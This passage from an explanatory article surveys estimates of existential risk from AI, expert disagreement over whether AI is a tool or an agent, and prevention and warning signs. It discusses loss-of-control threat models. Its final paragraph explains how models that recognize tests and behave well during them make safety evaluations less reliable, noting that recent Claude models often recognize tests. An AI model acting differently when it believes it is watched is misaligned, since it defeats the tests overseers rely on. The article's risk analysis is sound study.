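Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are still the best known. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from all natural causes. The one in six covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, although *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents it as a chance of extinction. The same paper reports that by March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points.

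| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 because of AI | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 because of AI | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
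| 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 because of AI | About 3% |

The summit estimate comes from people who had mostly chosen to work on these risks. One of them put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave an even higher average, 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and rapid progress in AI since 2023.

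Some people who build AI systems are also alarmed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate from September. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. People could survive a loss of control, so his warning is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

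Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about what kind of threat AI would be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. If AI is a tool, the danger comes mainly from accidents and from the people who use it. If it is an agent, it may work around attempts to stop it. More surveys will not settle which view is right, but experiments on how AI systems behave could help.

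### Prevention and warning signs

People can measure the danger from natural hazards and prepare for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Astronomers can publish these paths without making an impact more likely. Food stores and scattered refuges help even against hazards nobody has predicted.

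If AI displaced humans, there would be no attacker to deter. The warning signs would be economic and political, such as a falling share of income going to workers, or a government that raises most of its money from AI companies. Prevention would require rules that bind all the competitors. For other side effects, it may be enough to measure the damage early and make whoever causes it pay, if they don't want to cause it.

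Defenders against a deliberate attack need to keep dangerous capabilities away from anyone who might use them, and avoid revealing where the defences are weak. An AI would need to meet all four of RAND's requirements to succeed, so defenders could stop it by blocking any one of them. Keeping AI systems away from critical infrastructure would help even if nobody could be sure what aims the systems had. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers build security into their systems from the start and develop a strong safety culture. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, which would reduce the danger whether or not an AI was behind it.

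Warning signs are less reliable when an agent can hide them. Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models can recognize the test and behave well during it, and the test therefore catches only 20% of them, a model that passes has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. Recent Claude models often recognize tests, so developers also need to check how the models behave when they think they are doing real work.
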